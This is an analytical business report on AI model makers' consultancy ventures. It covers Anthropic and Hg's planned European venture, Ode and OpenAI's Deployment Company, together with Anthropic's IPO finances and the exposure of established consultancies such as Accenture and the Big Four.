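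Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that DeployCo had bought Northslope, another firm that builds AI systems for businesses, in July. DeployCo then had several hundred engineers, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立"FDE公司*, 赵's Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report of 31 July. OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its own forward-deployed engineers temporarily. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had previously led a team of more than 100 such engineers at OpenAI.

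At that point DeployCo was still choosing its first clients and planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. Its partners own or sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, but that figure is a count of possible introductions, not customers. The work that Tomoro did before the sale is also not part of DeployCo's own record.

The clearest published result comes from OpenAI's in-house engineers, whose work DeployCo is meant to extend. BBVA's own staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested building it differently, with some AI agents checking the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. That still leaves one answer in five wrong, which is too many for a bank to lend without a person checking, so the tool can help a credit analyst but not replace one. BBVA is also one of DeployCo's founding partners,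 so, like Gray, it has an interest in reporting success.

Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme, said a client usually gets one to five engineers for a period of a few months to several years. If DeployCo works the same way, even several hundred engineers can serve only a small part of those 2,000 businesses at once.

### The two companies compared

The table gives the latest figures available for each company. For DeployCo, the clients and staff are those of late July.

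| | Ode | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Money | about $1.5bn in commitments | more than $4bn |
| Control | separate company; voting rights undisclosed | OpenAI has a majority and controls it |
| Owners | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and six other investors | OpenAI and 19 partners, led by TPG |
| Guaranteed return | none known | at least 17.5%, with capped profits, as reported |
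| Clients | several dozen, about half of them investors' portfolio companies | still choosing the first |
| Acquisitions | Fractional AI, Casper Studios | Tomoro, Northslope |
| Engineers | about 100, before buying Casper Studios | several hundred |

Who controls each company probably matters most to a client. OpenAI describes DeployCo as an extension of itself and promises customers the same experience from either. That suits a company already committed to OpenAI's models, but one that has not yet chosen a model may prefer Ode, whose engineers can at least recommend a competitor's. Neither company's advice is fully independent, since a model maker has invested in each.

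### What the European venture has in common with them

The European venture's known features are closer to Ode's than to DeployCo's. It is planned as a separate company funded by Anthropic and a private-equity firm. Its engineers would work inside clients' businesses, and it would serve both that firm's portfolio companies and outside clients. Anthropic is using its own money and Hg is investing through its funds, according to 凤凰网's sources.

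Ode's clients and the European venture's may be more alike than the two announcements suggest, because Ode already works for several software companies of the kind the European venture is meant to serve. One of them, LogicGate, would fit easily into Hg's portfolio, and Ode built it the kind of agent that the European venture's engineers are supposed to help design.

Comparisons of size are guesswork. Hellman & Friedman manages about $115bn, only slightly more than Hg, and reportedly put $300m into Ode, so Hg could presumably afford a similar sum. But Ode has nine backers and the whole American market, and Hg may see no need to spend so much on a company that starts with offices in two cities. There is no good reason to expect another $1.5bn, still less a guaranteed return like the one OpenAI reportedly offered.

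The European venture may also start by buying a consultancy. Both American companies did so within weeks, and Hg intends to keep its Catalyst team separate, so the new company would need to find engineers elsewhere. It could also follow Ode's example on fees, code ownership and the freedom to use other companies' models, but Ode's terms do not bind it. Code ownership will be important to clients that want to sell what the engineers build.

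OpenAI will also operate in Europe. Through Tomoro, DeployCo gained a British team with European clients before Anthropic and Hg announced their consultancy. DeployCo's investors include BBVA and Capgemini, two large European companies. A London software company that wants engineers from a model maker's own venture may therefore be able to ask both ventures for a quote.

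## What was reported in October 2026 and what Hg confirmed in November

### The *Financial Times* report

The *Financial Times* first reported the plan for the European venture on Friday 23 October 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and Hg declined to comment. City AM, a London business newspaper, asked for comment that afternoon. Hg declined again, and City AM's article, *Anthropic partners with British private equity firm to launch consultancy arm* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), included no reply from Anthropic.

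Other outlets repeated the story within hours, but they all took the terms of the deal from the *Financial Times*, so their reports don't independently confirm those terms. They differed slightly on how far the deal had progressed. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was planning to back the company, while The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) and 凤凰网 reported that it had already agreed to. The second version is probably right, because Hg announced an agreement 11 days later and investors seldom negotiate a deal like this from scratch that quickly.

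According to these accounts, the new company would be independent and launch by the end of 2026 with offices in London and Berlin. It would place engineers and consultants inside European businesses to design AI products or help with projects already under way. Most clients would be companies that sell software to other businesses, and the rest would come from other white-collar industries. Hg's portfolio companies could hire it too. Anthropic would pay for its share from its own balance sheet, and Hg would invest through the funds it manages, including HgT.

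"Independent" most likely means that the company is legally separate from both backers. In the coverage, only City AM's headline, which called it a "consultancy arm", suggests that Anthropic would control it. A separate company can take in other shareholders and give its engineers shares, which helps attract good engineers when they have many other offers.

None of the accounts explains the choice of cities. Hg is based in London, and some of its AI engineers already work there. Berlin would give the consultancy a base inside the European Union. An EU citizen employed in Berlin can generally spend six months at a client in Paris without a permit, while a British engineer from the London office may well need one. Hg's portfolio also includes German software companies that the consultancy could serve. One is Lucanet, which makes finance software and is based in Berlin. Hg also invested in Diamant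 Software, which makes accounting programs, in November 2025, according to HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces an investment in Diamant Software* (2025).

If the company fails, Anthropic's shareholders would bear Anthropic's loss. The loss on Hg's part of the money would fall mostly on the pension funds and other institutions that invest in its funds, and on the shareholders of HgT. Hg's partners also have savings in the funds and would earn a smaller share of the profits, but the firm itself would lose much less than its clients.

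This would be Anthropic's first investment in a standalone European consultancy. Anthropic has other private-equity partners in Europe, whom Stanciuc mentions but doesn't name, and it may still be free to set up something similar with one of them.

### How the venture would fit with Hg's own AI team

Hg's announcements fit the report that the venture would work alongside Hg's 150 or so AI specialists. On 2 November, the day before it confirmed the investment, Hg (2026) renamed its Value Creation Team as Hg Catalyst, which it is unlikely to have done if it were about to close the team. Until then, Catalyst had been the name of the unit within the team that builds AI products.

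Catalyst has few permanent staff for its size. Only 20 of the product unit's 100 or so people are in-house, and the rest are contractors, according to Edison's *HgT — Key takeaways from the 2026 CMD*. HgT pays Edison for its research, but these figures do little to promote HgT, so there is no obvious reason to doubt them. Contractors can leave at short notice and take what they have learned with them. They would also be natural recruits for the venture, although no moves have been publicly reported.

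Hg pays for the existing team from its own balance sheet, investing more than $80m a year in its AI work, according to Edison. The money for the venture comes from Hg's funds and, once it opens, from clients' fees, so Hg can give its companies access to more engineers without spending much more of its own money.

For a portfolio company, the choice between Catalyst and the venture may depend mainly on price. Hg does not appear to have published whether it charges its companies for Catalyst's work, or how much. If Hg bears most of the cost, a company would presumably ask Catalyst first and hire the venture when Catalyst is busy. That could happen often, because Hg owns around 60 companies, and a unit of 100 people could handle only 25 projects at a time if each needed a team of four.

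The venture's work overlaps a good deal with that of Catalyst. By June, Hg had completed more than 100 AI product builds, according to HgCapital Trust (2026), and Edison reports that it can take a product from start to rollout within three months. The venture's engineers are also supposed to help design AI products, so its main advantages for one of Hg's companies would be extra staff and closer contact with Anthropic. Companies outside Hg's portfolio can't choose between the two, because Catalyst works only for portfolio companies.

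### The announcements of 3 November

On 3 November, Hg issued a press release from London, and HgCapital Trust (HgT) published a notice through the stock exchange. HgT wrote on its website that Hg had agreed to invest in a new company for "AI transformation", "with participation from Anthropic and angel investors" (HgCapital Trust, 2026).

The website Investegate, which republishes stock-exchange announcements, has an AI-written summary of HgCapital Trust's notice that lists four sources of money for the company: HgT, institutions investing through the Hg Saturn fund, Anthropic, and angel investors. According to the summary, the company will launch later in 2026, and its forward-deployed engineers will build on Claude and help European customers get from pilots, or small trials, to "measurable operational impact". The terms are undisclosed. An AI-written summary can contain errors, but HgT's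 own sentence confirms the agreement and the involvement of Anthropic and the angel investors.

The table compares the two sets of information. "Not mentioned" refers to the summary and to HgT's sentence.

| | October report | November announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's role | backs the company with Hg | confirmed as an investor |
| Legal form | independent company | confirmed |
| Hg's money | from its funds, including HgT | confirmed, with Hg Saturn named |
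| Other investors | none named | angel investors |
| Launch | by the end of 2026 | confirmed |
| AI model | not specified | Claude |
| Clients | mainly business-software companies | European customers |
| Offices | London and Berlin | not mentioned |
| Work for Hg's companies | yes | not mentioned |
| Size of the investment | not given | undisclosed |

The biggest change is in which backer is more prominent. In October, most headlines described the company as Anthropic's project, with Hg as its partner. HgT's sentence describes Hg as the investor and Anthropic as a participant. In start-up funding, "with participation from" usually introduces investors who joined a round led by someone else. If the phrase has its usual meaning here, Hg negotiated the terms and may be putting in more than Anthropic. But HgT was describing its own manager's deal and would naturally put Hg first, so the wording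 is only a hint about who owns more.

Angel investors are wealthy individuals who put their own money into young companies, usually in smaller amounts than a private-equity fund would. Many are founders or senior managers in the same industry. Here they might bring engineers or introduce the company to its first outside clients, which would help it more than their money. Their involvement also suggests that the company already has founders, since angels tend to choose whom to back. No angel or founder appears to have been named publicly.

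The description of the work has changed too. The October report emphasised designing AI products that a software company would sell to its own customers. "Operational impact" sounds more like improving how a client runs its business, for example by answering support requests faster. The description is only one sentence long, though, and the company may well do both. Keeping the promise of measurable results will also require a baseline, which Ode's published figure for Sphera lacked.

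According to the headline of Hg's press release, the new company is raising funding. This normally means that a company issues new shares and keeps the money, rather than an existing owner selling their stake. HgT's phrase "agreement to invest" doesn't make clear whether the investors had paid anything by 3 November.

### Why the Saturn fund is a surprising choice

Saturn usually invests more than $1bn in a company, but that is a poor guide to the size of this deal, because the money normally buys an established business with customers and profits. Hg does not seem to have explained why it chose Saturn over Genesis and Mercury, its two series for smaller companies. It may have done so because Saturn had plenty of money available. HgT alone had committed $1bn to the fourth Saturn fund, according to Edison (2025), compared with €350m for the latest Genesis fund and €150m for the latest Mercury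 fund.

The choice creates a possible conflict of interest between Hg's own clients, similar to Blackstone's with Ode. Institutions in the Saturn fund will own part of the venture and gain from high fees. As far as is known, those in the Genesis and Mercury funds will not own a share, but their companies may be paying the fees. The problem is smaller for an institution that invests in all three series, as HgT does. The others would want to know that the companies they own can turn the venture down or get a competing quote.

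The investment also differs from Hg's usual ones because the company will start without subscriptions or loyal customers, and its costs will rise with each new client.

Hg could still gain a lot from a venture that makes only modest profits. HgT's companies were valued at an average of 22.6 times their EBITDA after the third quarter, according to an AI-written summary of a report by Edison Investment Research. Suppose the venture charges one of them £2m for a project and keeps £400,000 as profit. If the project raises the client's EBITDA by £1m a year, the average multiple would add about £22.6m to the client's value. A buyer would pay that much only if the improvement looked likely to last, and many AI projects will achieve less. But even with a tenth of that increase, Hg's funds would gain several times more from the client's higher value than from the venture's profit.

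### What the investment could mean for HgT

HgT normally publishes the amount it is investing, even when the other terms of a deal are secret. HgCapital Trust's *HG Announces An Investment in OneStream* gives a figure of about £93m for OneStream, a Nasdaq-listed finance-software company in which the Saturn fund also invested. HgT put about £19m into Diamant. *HG Announces an Investment in Rightsline* gives a figure of about £11m for a much smaller deal.

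The summary of HgT's notice describes the size of the investment in the venture as unspecified. The amount may be too small to matter to shareholders, or the investors may plan to pay in stages and not have a final figure. Anthropic was about two weeks from listing its shares, so it may instead have wanted to keep the price of a new investment private. No public information favours one of these explanations over the others.

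In October HgCapital Trust estimated its net assets at £2.4bn, or 529.5p a share. Each £10m it put into the venture would be about 0.4% of that, or roughly 2p a share, which shareholders would lose if the venture failed completely. By comparison, the sale of Gen II, a company that administers investment funds, was expected to add 4.0p a share. An investment as large as the one in OneStream would be almost 4% of net assets.

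HgT also had £347m in liquid resources for future investments, which would be enough for a large stake in a new consultancy. Besides cash, this figure includes money that HgT can still borrow from its bank and the effect of deals it has announced but not completed. HgT's £71m from the sale of Gen II, for instance, is due only in 2027. HgT has also promised about £2.0bn to Hg's future deals, nearly six times its liquid resources. Listed private-equity trusts often promise more than they have available, because their managers call for the money over several years and sales bring in cash in the meantime. HgT can therefore afford to take part, but we can't tell from the £347m how much it will invest.

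HgT's cash figures may not show the amount for some time. The results it published on 5 November cover the three months to the end of September, before Hg announced the agreement. The fourth Saturn fund also borrows to pay for its first deals, which delays HgT's payments by about 12 months, according to Edison's 2025 report. If the venture belongs to that fund, HgT might not pay for its share until late 2027.

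### What is still unknown in early December

The venture still has no public name. HgT usually names the company in its headlines, as it did this autumn for 3E, Gen II and EnterSoftone, but its 3 November headline refers only to "a new AI transformation company". HgT's website had listed nothing further about the venture by 28 November, and Hg's news page had listed nothing about it by 2 December. No chief executive, job advertisement, client or opening date appears to be public.

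Ode went without a name for ten weeks after its announcement, so the European venture's lack of one isn't a sign of trouble. But Ode found engineers faster, buying Fractional AI within 17 days. The European venture had announced no purchase by the same point, 20 November. It could still launch in December with a chief executive and a small team, and recruit most of its engineers next year.

Several of the terms that matter most to clients and shareholders are also missing:

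- how much each investor is paying and what share of the company it gets
- who appoints the directors, and which decisions Anthropic or Hg can block
- whether engineers may use a rival's model when it suits the job better
- whether Anthropic will supply some of the engineers
- what clients will pay, and who will own the software
- whether the company can work for businesses that compete with Hg's

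The ownership split alone would not show who controls the company. An investor with 20% of the shares can have the right to appoint a director or block the budget, the hiring of a chief executive or a sale. Anthropic might want a veto over the use of models other than its own, and Hg might want one over a sale, since its funds eventually have to return money to their investors.

A consultancy can build on Claude without using it exclusively, as Ode does. A Claude-only rule would be awkward for Hg's companies, some of which already use AI tools from other suppliers. But Anthropic earns usage revenue only when clients run Claude, so it has a reason to discourage alternatives.

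There seems to be no public promise about engineers for Europe like the one Anthropic made for Ode in May. Such a promise would matter to clients because close contact with Anthropic is one of the few things an ordinary consultancy cannot easily copy.

Some of the missing details may appear in official registers before the backers disclose them. If the company is British, Companies House, the public register, will show its directors and normally anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes. The company must also report each issue of new shares within a month, including the price paid, which would show how much it has raised. A German limited company must file a list of its shareholders and their stakes. If the investors own the company through a parent in another country, these records will show less. The shareholders' agreement, which usually contains any rights to block decisions,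 can stay private in both countries.

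## What the venture offers Anthropic as a newly listed company

Anthropic could earn money from the European venture in two ways. It would own part of a consultancy that may make a profit, and the consultancy's clients would pay to run Claude, possibly for years. The payments for Claude are probably worth much more than the profit, but both would be small for a company that took in $17bn in the third quarter of 2026.

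### Slower growth and a very large computing bill

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), three days after the *Financial Times* reported the plan for the venture. Its revenue had grown from $41m in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $4.6bn in 2025 and $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists two sources of this revenue, metered usage and subscriptions.

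Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, after a 144% rise in that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Investors already knew roughly what to expect, because Anthropic had told them on 14 October that revenue was $16.8bn (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The next day, Blodget (2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*) argued that sales had barely grown between July and September.

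In *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, 赵 estimates the monthly figures from a run rate of $65bn at the end of July, or about $5.4bn for the month. To reach $17bn for the quarter, sales needed to grow by only about 4% a month in August and September, down from a monthly rate of roughly 33% earlier in the year. Growth of 4% a month is still about 60% a year, but Anthropic's spending plans depend on a lot of growth.

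The slowdown has several possible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a strong competing model from OpenAI and users' dislike of some Claude models, but thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses, in which spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July. Lower prices and discounts also took about $600m off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Engineers inside a client's business can find more work for Claude, but they can do little about an unpopular model or price competition.

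Costs rose faster than sales. Operating expenses went from $10.6bn to $17.5bn, and an operating profit of $974m became a loss of $567m. Anthropic blamed this mainly on short-term contracts for computing capacity, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. The expenses also included $2bn in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn, so the loss does not mean that running Claude loses money.

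The net loss for the first nine months of the year was far larger, at $104bn, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it might have to give these lenders became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company as a result.

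The computing contracts are more serious. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895bn, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or around 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus put the figure at at least $518bn over ten years, and Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that, according to 赵. It will therefore have to pay for much of this capacity whether or not customers use it. A tool that a client runs every working day helps to fill that capacity, which is probably the venture's main financial attraction for Anthropic.

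### The share sale of 19 November

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3bn at $83 a share, more than any previous offering. The shares opened at $111.50, which put the company on course for a valuation of about $2tn, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* that the shares closed just above $97, on a day when the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. At that price the company was worth roughly $1.7tn.

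Anthropic may not have received all of the $81.3bn, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Even the full amount would cover only about 9% of the company's spending commitments. However, Anthropic already had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the sale.

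As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish results every quarter, and disappointing results can cut its share price within minutes. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that the need for steady growth and profit will affect how Anthropic prices and packages its products. The new shareholders have little direct power, though, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. If the venture lost money for a few years, shareholders could complain or sell, but they could not force Anthropic to abandon it.

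Stanciuc described the venture as another route to revenue for a company that was spending heavily on data centres before its listing. Anthropic does not seem to have used the venture to promote its shares. It declined to comment in October, and Hg and its trust made the announcements in November. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because American rules restrict what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares.

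### A share of the profit and payment for usage

As a part-owner, Anthropic is entitled to a share of the consultancy's earnings, which it could receive as dividends or as a gain from selling its stake for more than it paid. Usage revenue, by contrast, can continue for years after the engineers have left. Anthropic already earns most of its money from usage, since subscriptions brought in less than 20% of its revenue in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the prospectus.

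The table compares the two for one client, using invented numbers. The client pays $1m for a tool and then $20,000 a month to run Claude in it for four years. The consultancy keeps 15% of its fee as profit, and Anthropic owns 30% of the consultancy. Half of the usage revenue goes on computing, close to the 48% of revenue that Rijo gives for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs.

| Invented example | Project fee | Four years of usage |
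|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $1,000,000 | $960,000 |
| Cost of the work | $850,000, mostly salaries | $480,000, mostly computing |
| Profit | $150,000 | $480,000 |
| Anthropic's part | $45,000 | $480,000 |

The client pays about the same for the project as for using the tool, but Anthropic gets more than ten times as much from the usage. It makes $10,000 a month from the tool after computing costs, so after four and a half months it has earned more from usage than from its share of the project profit.

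Falling prices would narrow the gap. If Claude became 30% cheaper each year and the client's usage stayed the same, four years of usage would bring in about $608,000. Anthropic would keep $304,000 of this if its computing costs fell at the same rate. Such a price drop is quite possible, because one index of Anthropic's token prices had reached a record low by October. Lower prices might also lead a client to use Claude for more tasks.

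Anthropic would also keep less if the client bought Claude through a cloud company. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, which take a cut. If the partner in the example kept a fifth of the payments, Anthropic's profit would fall from $480,000 to $288,000. Its reported revenue would still be $960,000, because Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and the partner's cut as a cost. Goldman Sachs has pointed out that this accounting makes Anthropic's sales look larger relative to OpenAI's, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* made a similar criticism in June.

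The biggest uncertainty is whether the client would have used Claude anyway. If another consultancy would have built the same tool on Claude a month later, the venture has added little more than the $45,000 and one month of usage. If the client would otherwise have chosen OpenAI, or built nothing because it could not find engineers, the venture has added the $45,000 and all of the usage. There will probably be clients of both kinds, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the venture.

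### Why the engineers would work for a separate company

A consultancy has to hire people to grow. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and brings in $400,000 in fees, the remaining $100,000 has to cover managers, offices, finding new clients and the weeks between projects when the engineer brings in no fees. Doubling the fees means roughly doubling the staff, so the margin stays about the same, and it may fall if good engineers become more expensive.

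Unlike a traditional software company, Anthropic has to pay for computing each time a customer uses its product, but it can still serve many more clients without hiring many more people. It had about 5,300 employees when it filed its prospectus, so second-quarter revenue was about $2.2m per employee, compared with $100,000 a quarter for the hypothetical engineer.

Anthropic's operating margin is not yet much higher than a consultancy's might be. Before share-based pay and the charity charges, it was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. The hypothetical consultancy also earns 15%. But Anthropic's margin is calculated after deducting the cost of developing new models, which it could spread over more sales as it grows. A consultancy has no comparable cost to spread.

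A separate company would keep most of the consultancy's costs out of Anthropic's operating results. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls another normally adds all of the other's sales and expenses to its own. If it only has significant influence, which usually means a stake of 20% to 50%, it reports its share of the other's profit or loss on a single line, typically below operating profit. If the venture lost $40m in its first year and Anthropic owned 30% of it, Anthropic would report a $12m loss on that line, and its operating margin would not change. If Anthropic controlled the venture, the whole $40m would count against its operating profit.

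The venture's terms are undisclosed, so its accounting treatment is unknown. Even if Anthropic owned less than half, accounting rules could treat it as controlling the venture if it directed the business and bore much of the risk. Whatever the treatment, if Anthropic lent the venture engineers, as it has with Ode, and kept paying them, their salaries would remain Anthropic's expenses.

### When the investors also own the customers

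Hg's funds will own part of the venture and already own dozens of its potential clients. Anthropic will also own part of it and will sell Claude to those clients. A portfolio company might therefore hire the venture's engineers mainly because its owner wants it to, and Anthropic would record the resulting usage like any other sale. Hg has also set its companies a target of 70% for the use of AI tools. A chief executive could move towards that target by using Claude heavily, even if this saved the company no money.

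Investors saw a version of this problem around 2000, when makers of telecoms equipment lent their customers money to buy it, and sales looked healthy until the customers could not repay. Anthropic's other relationships raise similar questions on a much larger scale, since Google and Amazon invest in it, supply its computing and resell its models. Google can also tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Such targets could give Anthropic a reason to want sales soon, whoever the customer is.

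Little of the money Anthropic puts into the venture would come straight back to it, because a consultancy spends most of its money on salaries. However, the venture could charge less than its work costs. If the $1m project in the example cost $1.3m to deliver, Anthropic, with a 30% stake, would bear $90,000 of the $300,000 loss, and the other investors would bear the rest. Anthropic would then report $240,000 a year in usage revenue. If its own sales staff had spent $300,000 to win the client, the full amount would have reduced its operating profit. Claude would therefore appear cheaper to sell than it really was. There is no evidence that the venture plans to charge less than its costs, but new companies often do this to win their first clients.

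The best reply to the objection is that clients will stop paying if the tools don't save them money or increase their sales. A client that pays by use can cut its bill in any month, and the fall in spending among the heaviest AI users since July suggests that some companies are watching what they spend. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that business customers, Anthropic's greatest strength, could become a weakness if they rebelled against the cost.

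Hg would also lose more than it gained from useless projects. A tool that costs one of its companies $240,000 a year and saves nothing reduces that company's EBITDA by the same amount. At 22.6 times EBITDA, the recent average valuation of HgT's companies, that would cut the company's value by about $5.4m. Hg's funds could not earn nearly that much from the venture's $150,000 profit on the project. A sensible owner would therefore want to shut the tool down, though perhaps not in the first year, when disappointing results can still look like temporary start-up problems.

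The most informative figure would be clients' spending on Claude one or two years after the engineers leave, published separately by the venture or Anthropic for Hg's companies and independent ones. If the tools are useful, similar shares of both groups should keep paying. If Hg's companies keep paying and the independent ones stop, Hg's influence is a more likely explanation. Companies that Hg later sells would provide another test, since their new owners would usually have no stake in the venture.

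Clients' savings, measured against a proper baseline, would also help, and the venture's profit or loss would show whether its fees cover its costs. Total usage revenue and the number of clients would not separate the two explanations. Anthropic's accounts may not help much either. Listed American companies must disclose significant dealings with businesses over which they have significant influence, but a sale to one of Hg's companies is an ordinary customer sale, and the amounts will probably be too small to report separately.

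### How much the venture could add

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185m a day. If all of Hg's roughly 60 companies paid $240,000 a year for Claude, as in the invented example, they would bring in $14.4m, which Anthropic earns in about two hours. On a more generous assumption, that each of their 140,000 employees uses $200 of Claude a month, they would bring in $336m a year, or 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of those employees presumably use Claude already.

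Products that Hg's companies sell could reach many more people. If a payroll company added an assistant built on Claude, and 50,000 of its customers each used $10 worth of Claude a month, Anthropic would receive $6m a year. It would need more than 100 such products to increase its revenue by 1%. Anthropic's share of the consultancy's profit would matter even less. At $45,000 a project, it would earn $4.5m from 100 projects.

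The possible loss is small as well. If Anthropic invested $300m, the amount it reportedly committed to Ode, and lost all of it, the loss would be about 0.2% of the money and credit it had available in September. Anthropic can easily afford the venture, even if most of the benefit is indirect.

One such benefit could be a stronger position in Europe. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or $1.5bn, came from outside the United States, though 东方财富网 gives no separate figure for Europe. Companies that build their first important tools on Claude may stay with it, because changing models means testing everything again. Much larger consultancies could also copy the venture's methods for their own clients. If a shortage of engineers is holding back AI use in mid-sized European companies, the extra usage from those consultancies could be worth far more to Anthropic than its stake in the venture.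 This would take several years, however, and Anthropic's prices will affect its results much more in the meantime. Price cuts and discounts took $600m off its growth in a single quarter, which is probably more than the venture's clients will spend on Claude in their first few years.

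## How the established consultancies responded and what they stand to lose

### The reaction in London

In the week after the *Financial Times* report, people in London's consulting industry told Ward-Brennan that the European venture was "unsurprising". Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the online broker IG, described it as Anthropic "parking its tanks on the European consultancy lawn" and thought the new company would probably have a great many potential customers.

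Both views could be right, since a firm can expect a competitor and still lose business to it. Consultants also have a reason to sound calm in the press, because their clients read the coverage.

Ward-Brennan's headline was that the consulting giants "aren't quaking", and her account of the market gives that some support. Advice on AI is already one of the few sources of growth for the large firms, and many of them now present themselves as technology companies. But they could still have reason to worry, because the European venture will also sell advice on AI.

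### The business they are defending

The Big Four's UK revenue rose by roughly 2% in their last financial year, which is probably less than inflation. General consulting and advisory work shrank, while compulsory regulatory work and specialised advice on AI and other technology grew. The venture can compete for the technology advice, but the regulatory work is fairly safe because the law requires larger companies to have an audit and only a registered auditor can sign one.

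Accenture is far larger than any of the Big Four's British businesses. Its revenue was $69.67bn in the year to August 2025, according to AP's *Accenture* (2025). Its new bookings, the value of contracts signed, were $80.6bn, including $5.9bn for generative AI, according to Investing.com's *Accenture tops Q4 estimates* (2025). Generative AI bookings had been $300m two years earlier (S&P Global, 2025).

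AI was therefore about 7% of Accenture's new business, but it makes up much more of the expected growth. In December 2025 analysts forecast AI bookings of $9.3bn and total bookings of $84.8bn in the following financial year. On those forecasts, AI would account for $3.4bn of a $4.2bn increase, and all other bookings would grow by about 1%.

*Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) reported that Accenture's bookings in the quarter to May 2026 were weaker than expected, particularly in managed services. In these contracts, a consultancy runs part of a client's operations, such as IT support, often for several years. Much of this is routine work that AI agents might take over, though clients may have held back for other reasons. Accenture's revenue for the quarter still rose 5.6% to $18.7bn.

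Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises mostly on strategy, had revenue of $14.4bn in 2025 and credited AI with its modest growth. City AM put AI-focused services at 40% of the total, or about $5.8bn. That is almost as much as Accenture's figure, on a fifth of the revenue, probably because the two firms count AI work differently. Accenture's figure covers contracts for generative AI, while BCG's may include older kinds of AI and projects in which AI plays only a part.

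The European venture alone could have little effect on figures like these. If it had 100 engineers and each brought in $400,000 a year, it would earn about 0.06% of Accenture's revenue. It would need more than 1,700 engineers to take 1%. Slowing Accenture's growth would be easier. A tenth of the expected rise in AI bookings is $340m, which 850 engineers could bring in each year. The OpenAI Deployment Company and Ode already have several hundred engineers between them, so the model makers' ventures could together reach 850 within a few years.

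Consultancies would face pressure on fees even without new competitors. Companies are demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). Suppose AI cuts a review from 1,000 hours to 600. A firm that bills £150 an hour loses £60,000 of its £150,000 fee. If it instead agrees a fixed price of £120,000, the client saves a fifth and the firm earns £200 an hour, but it has to find other work to fill the 400 hours it has saved.

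Forrester's *The Future Of AI Consulting Services Is Disruptively Bright* predicts that consultancies will move towards prices based on value and shared risk, and notes that they adapted to offshoring and cloud computing before. The comparison with offshoring is only partly reassuring, because a firm that moved work to India still charged for people's time, at a lower rate, whereas AI can remove the need for some of those people.

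### Anthropic's partners are also its competitors

Once the European venture opens, Accenture, Deloitte and PwC will be selling Claude through the Claude Partner Network in competition with a company that Anthropic partly owns.

Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, told Fortune in May that the network has several levels of certification, a register of skills and a platform for training and support. Each certificate belongs to the individual consultant, so someone who leaves Deloitte keeps it, and Anthropic can see who has which level of training. A new consultancy that needs engineers would find that register very useful. There is no sign that Anthropic has shared it with Ode or plans to share it with the European venture, but Anthropic's partners would be sensible to ask for a written promise that it won't.

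The large firms have moved closer to Anthropic since it began setting up companies of this kind. An earlier collaboration, announced in BCG (2023), gave BCG's consultants and clients access to Claude 2. In May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Ode, KPMG agreed to give Claude to all of its 276,000 people and to build it into Digital Gateway, its platform for client work. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that PwC announced its own Claude deal in the same week. KPMG had presumably been negotiating for months, but it went ahead knowing that Anthropic was backing a competitor.

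Accenture's position is the most complicated. In September Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by installing Claude, and it may lose clients to Anthropic's ventures. A firm in that position would probably keep any complaints private, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence that Accenture isn't worried.

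The investor Chamath Palihapitiya compared such partnerships to "letting the fox into the hen house". Critics fear that model makers will learn the business from consultancies' client work and then do it themselves. In response, KPMG says its client data will stay in its own secure environment and will not be used to train Claude. Even with those protections, Anthropic could learn a good deal about which services sell by helping KPMG build them.

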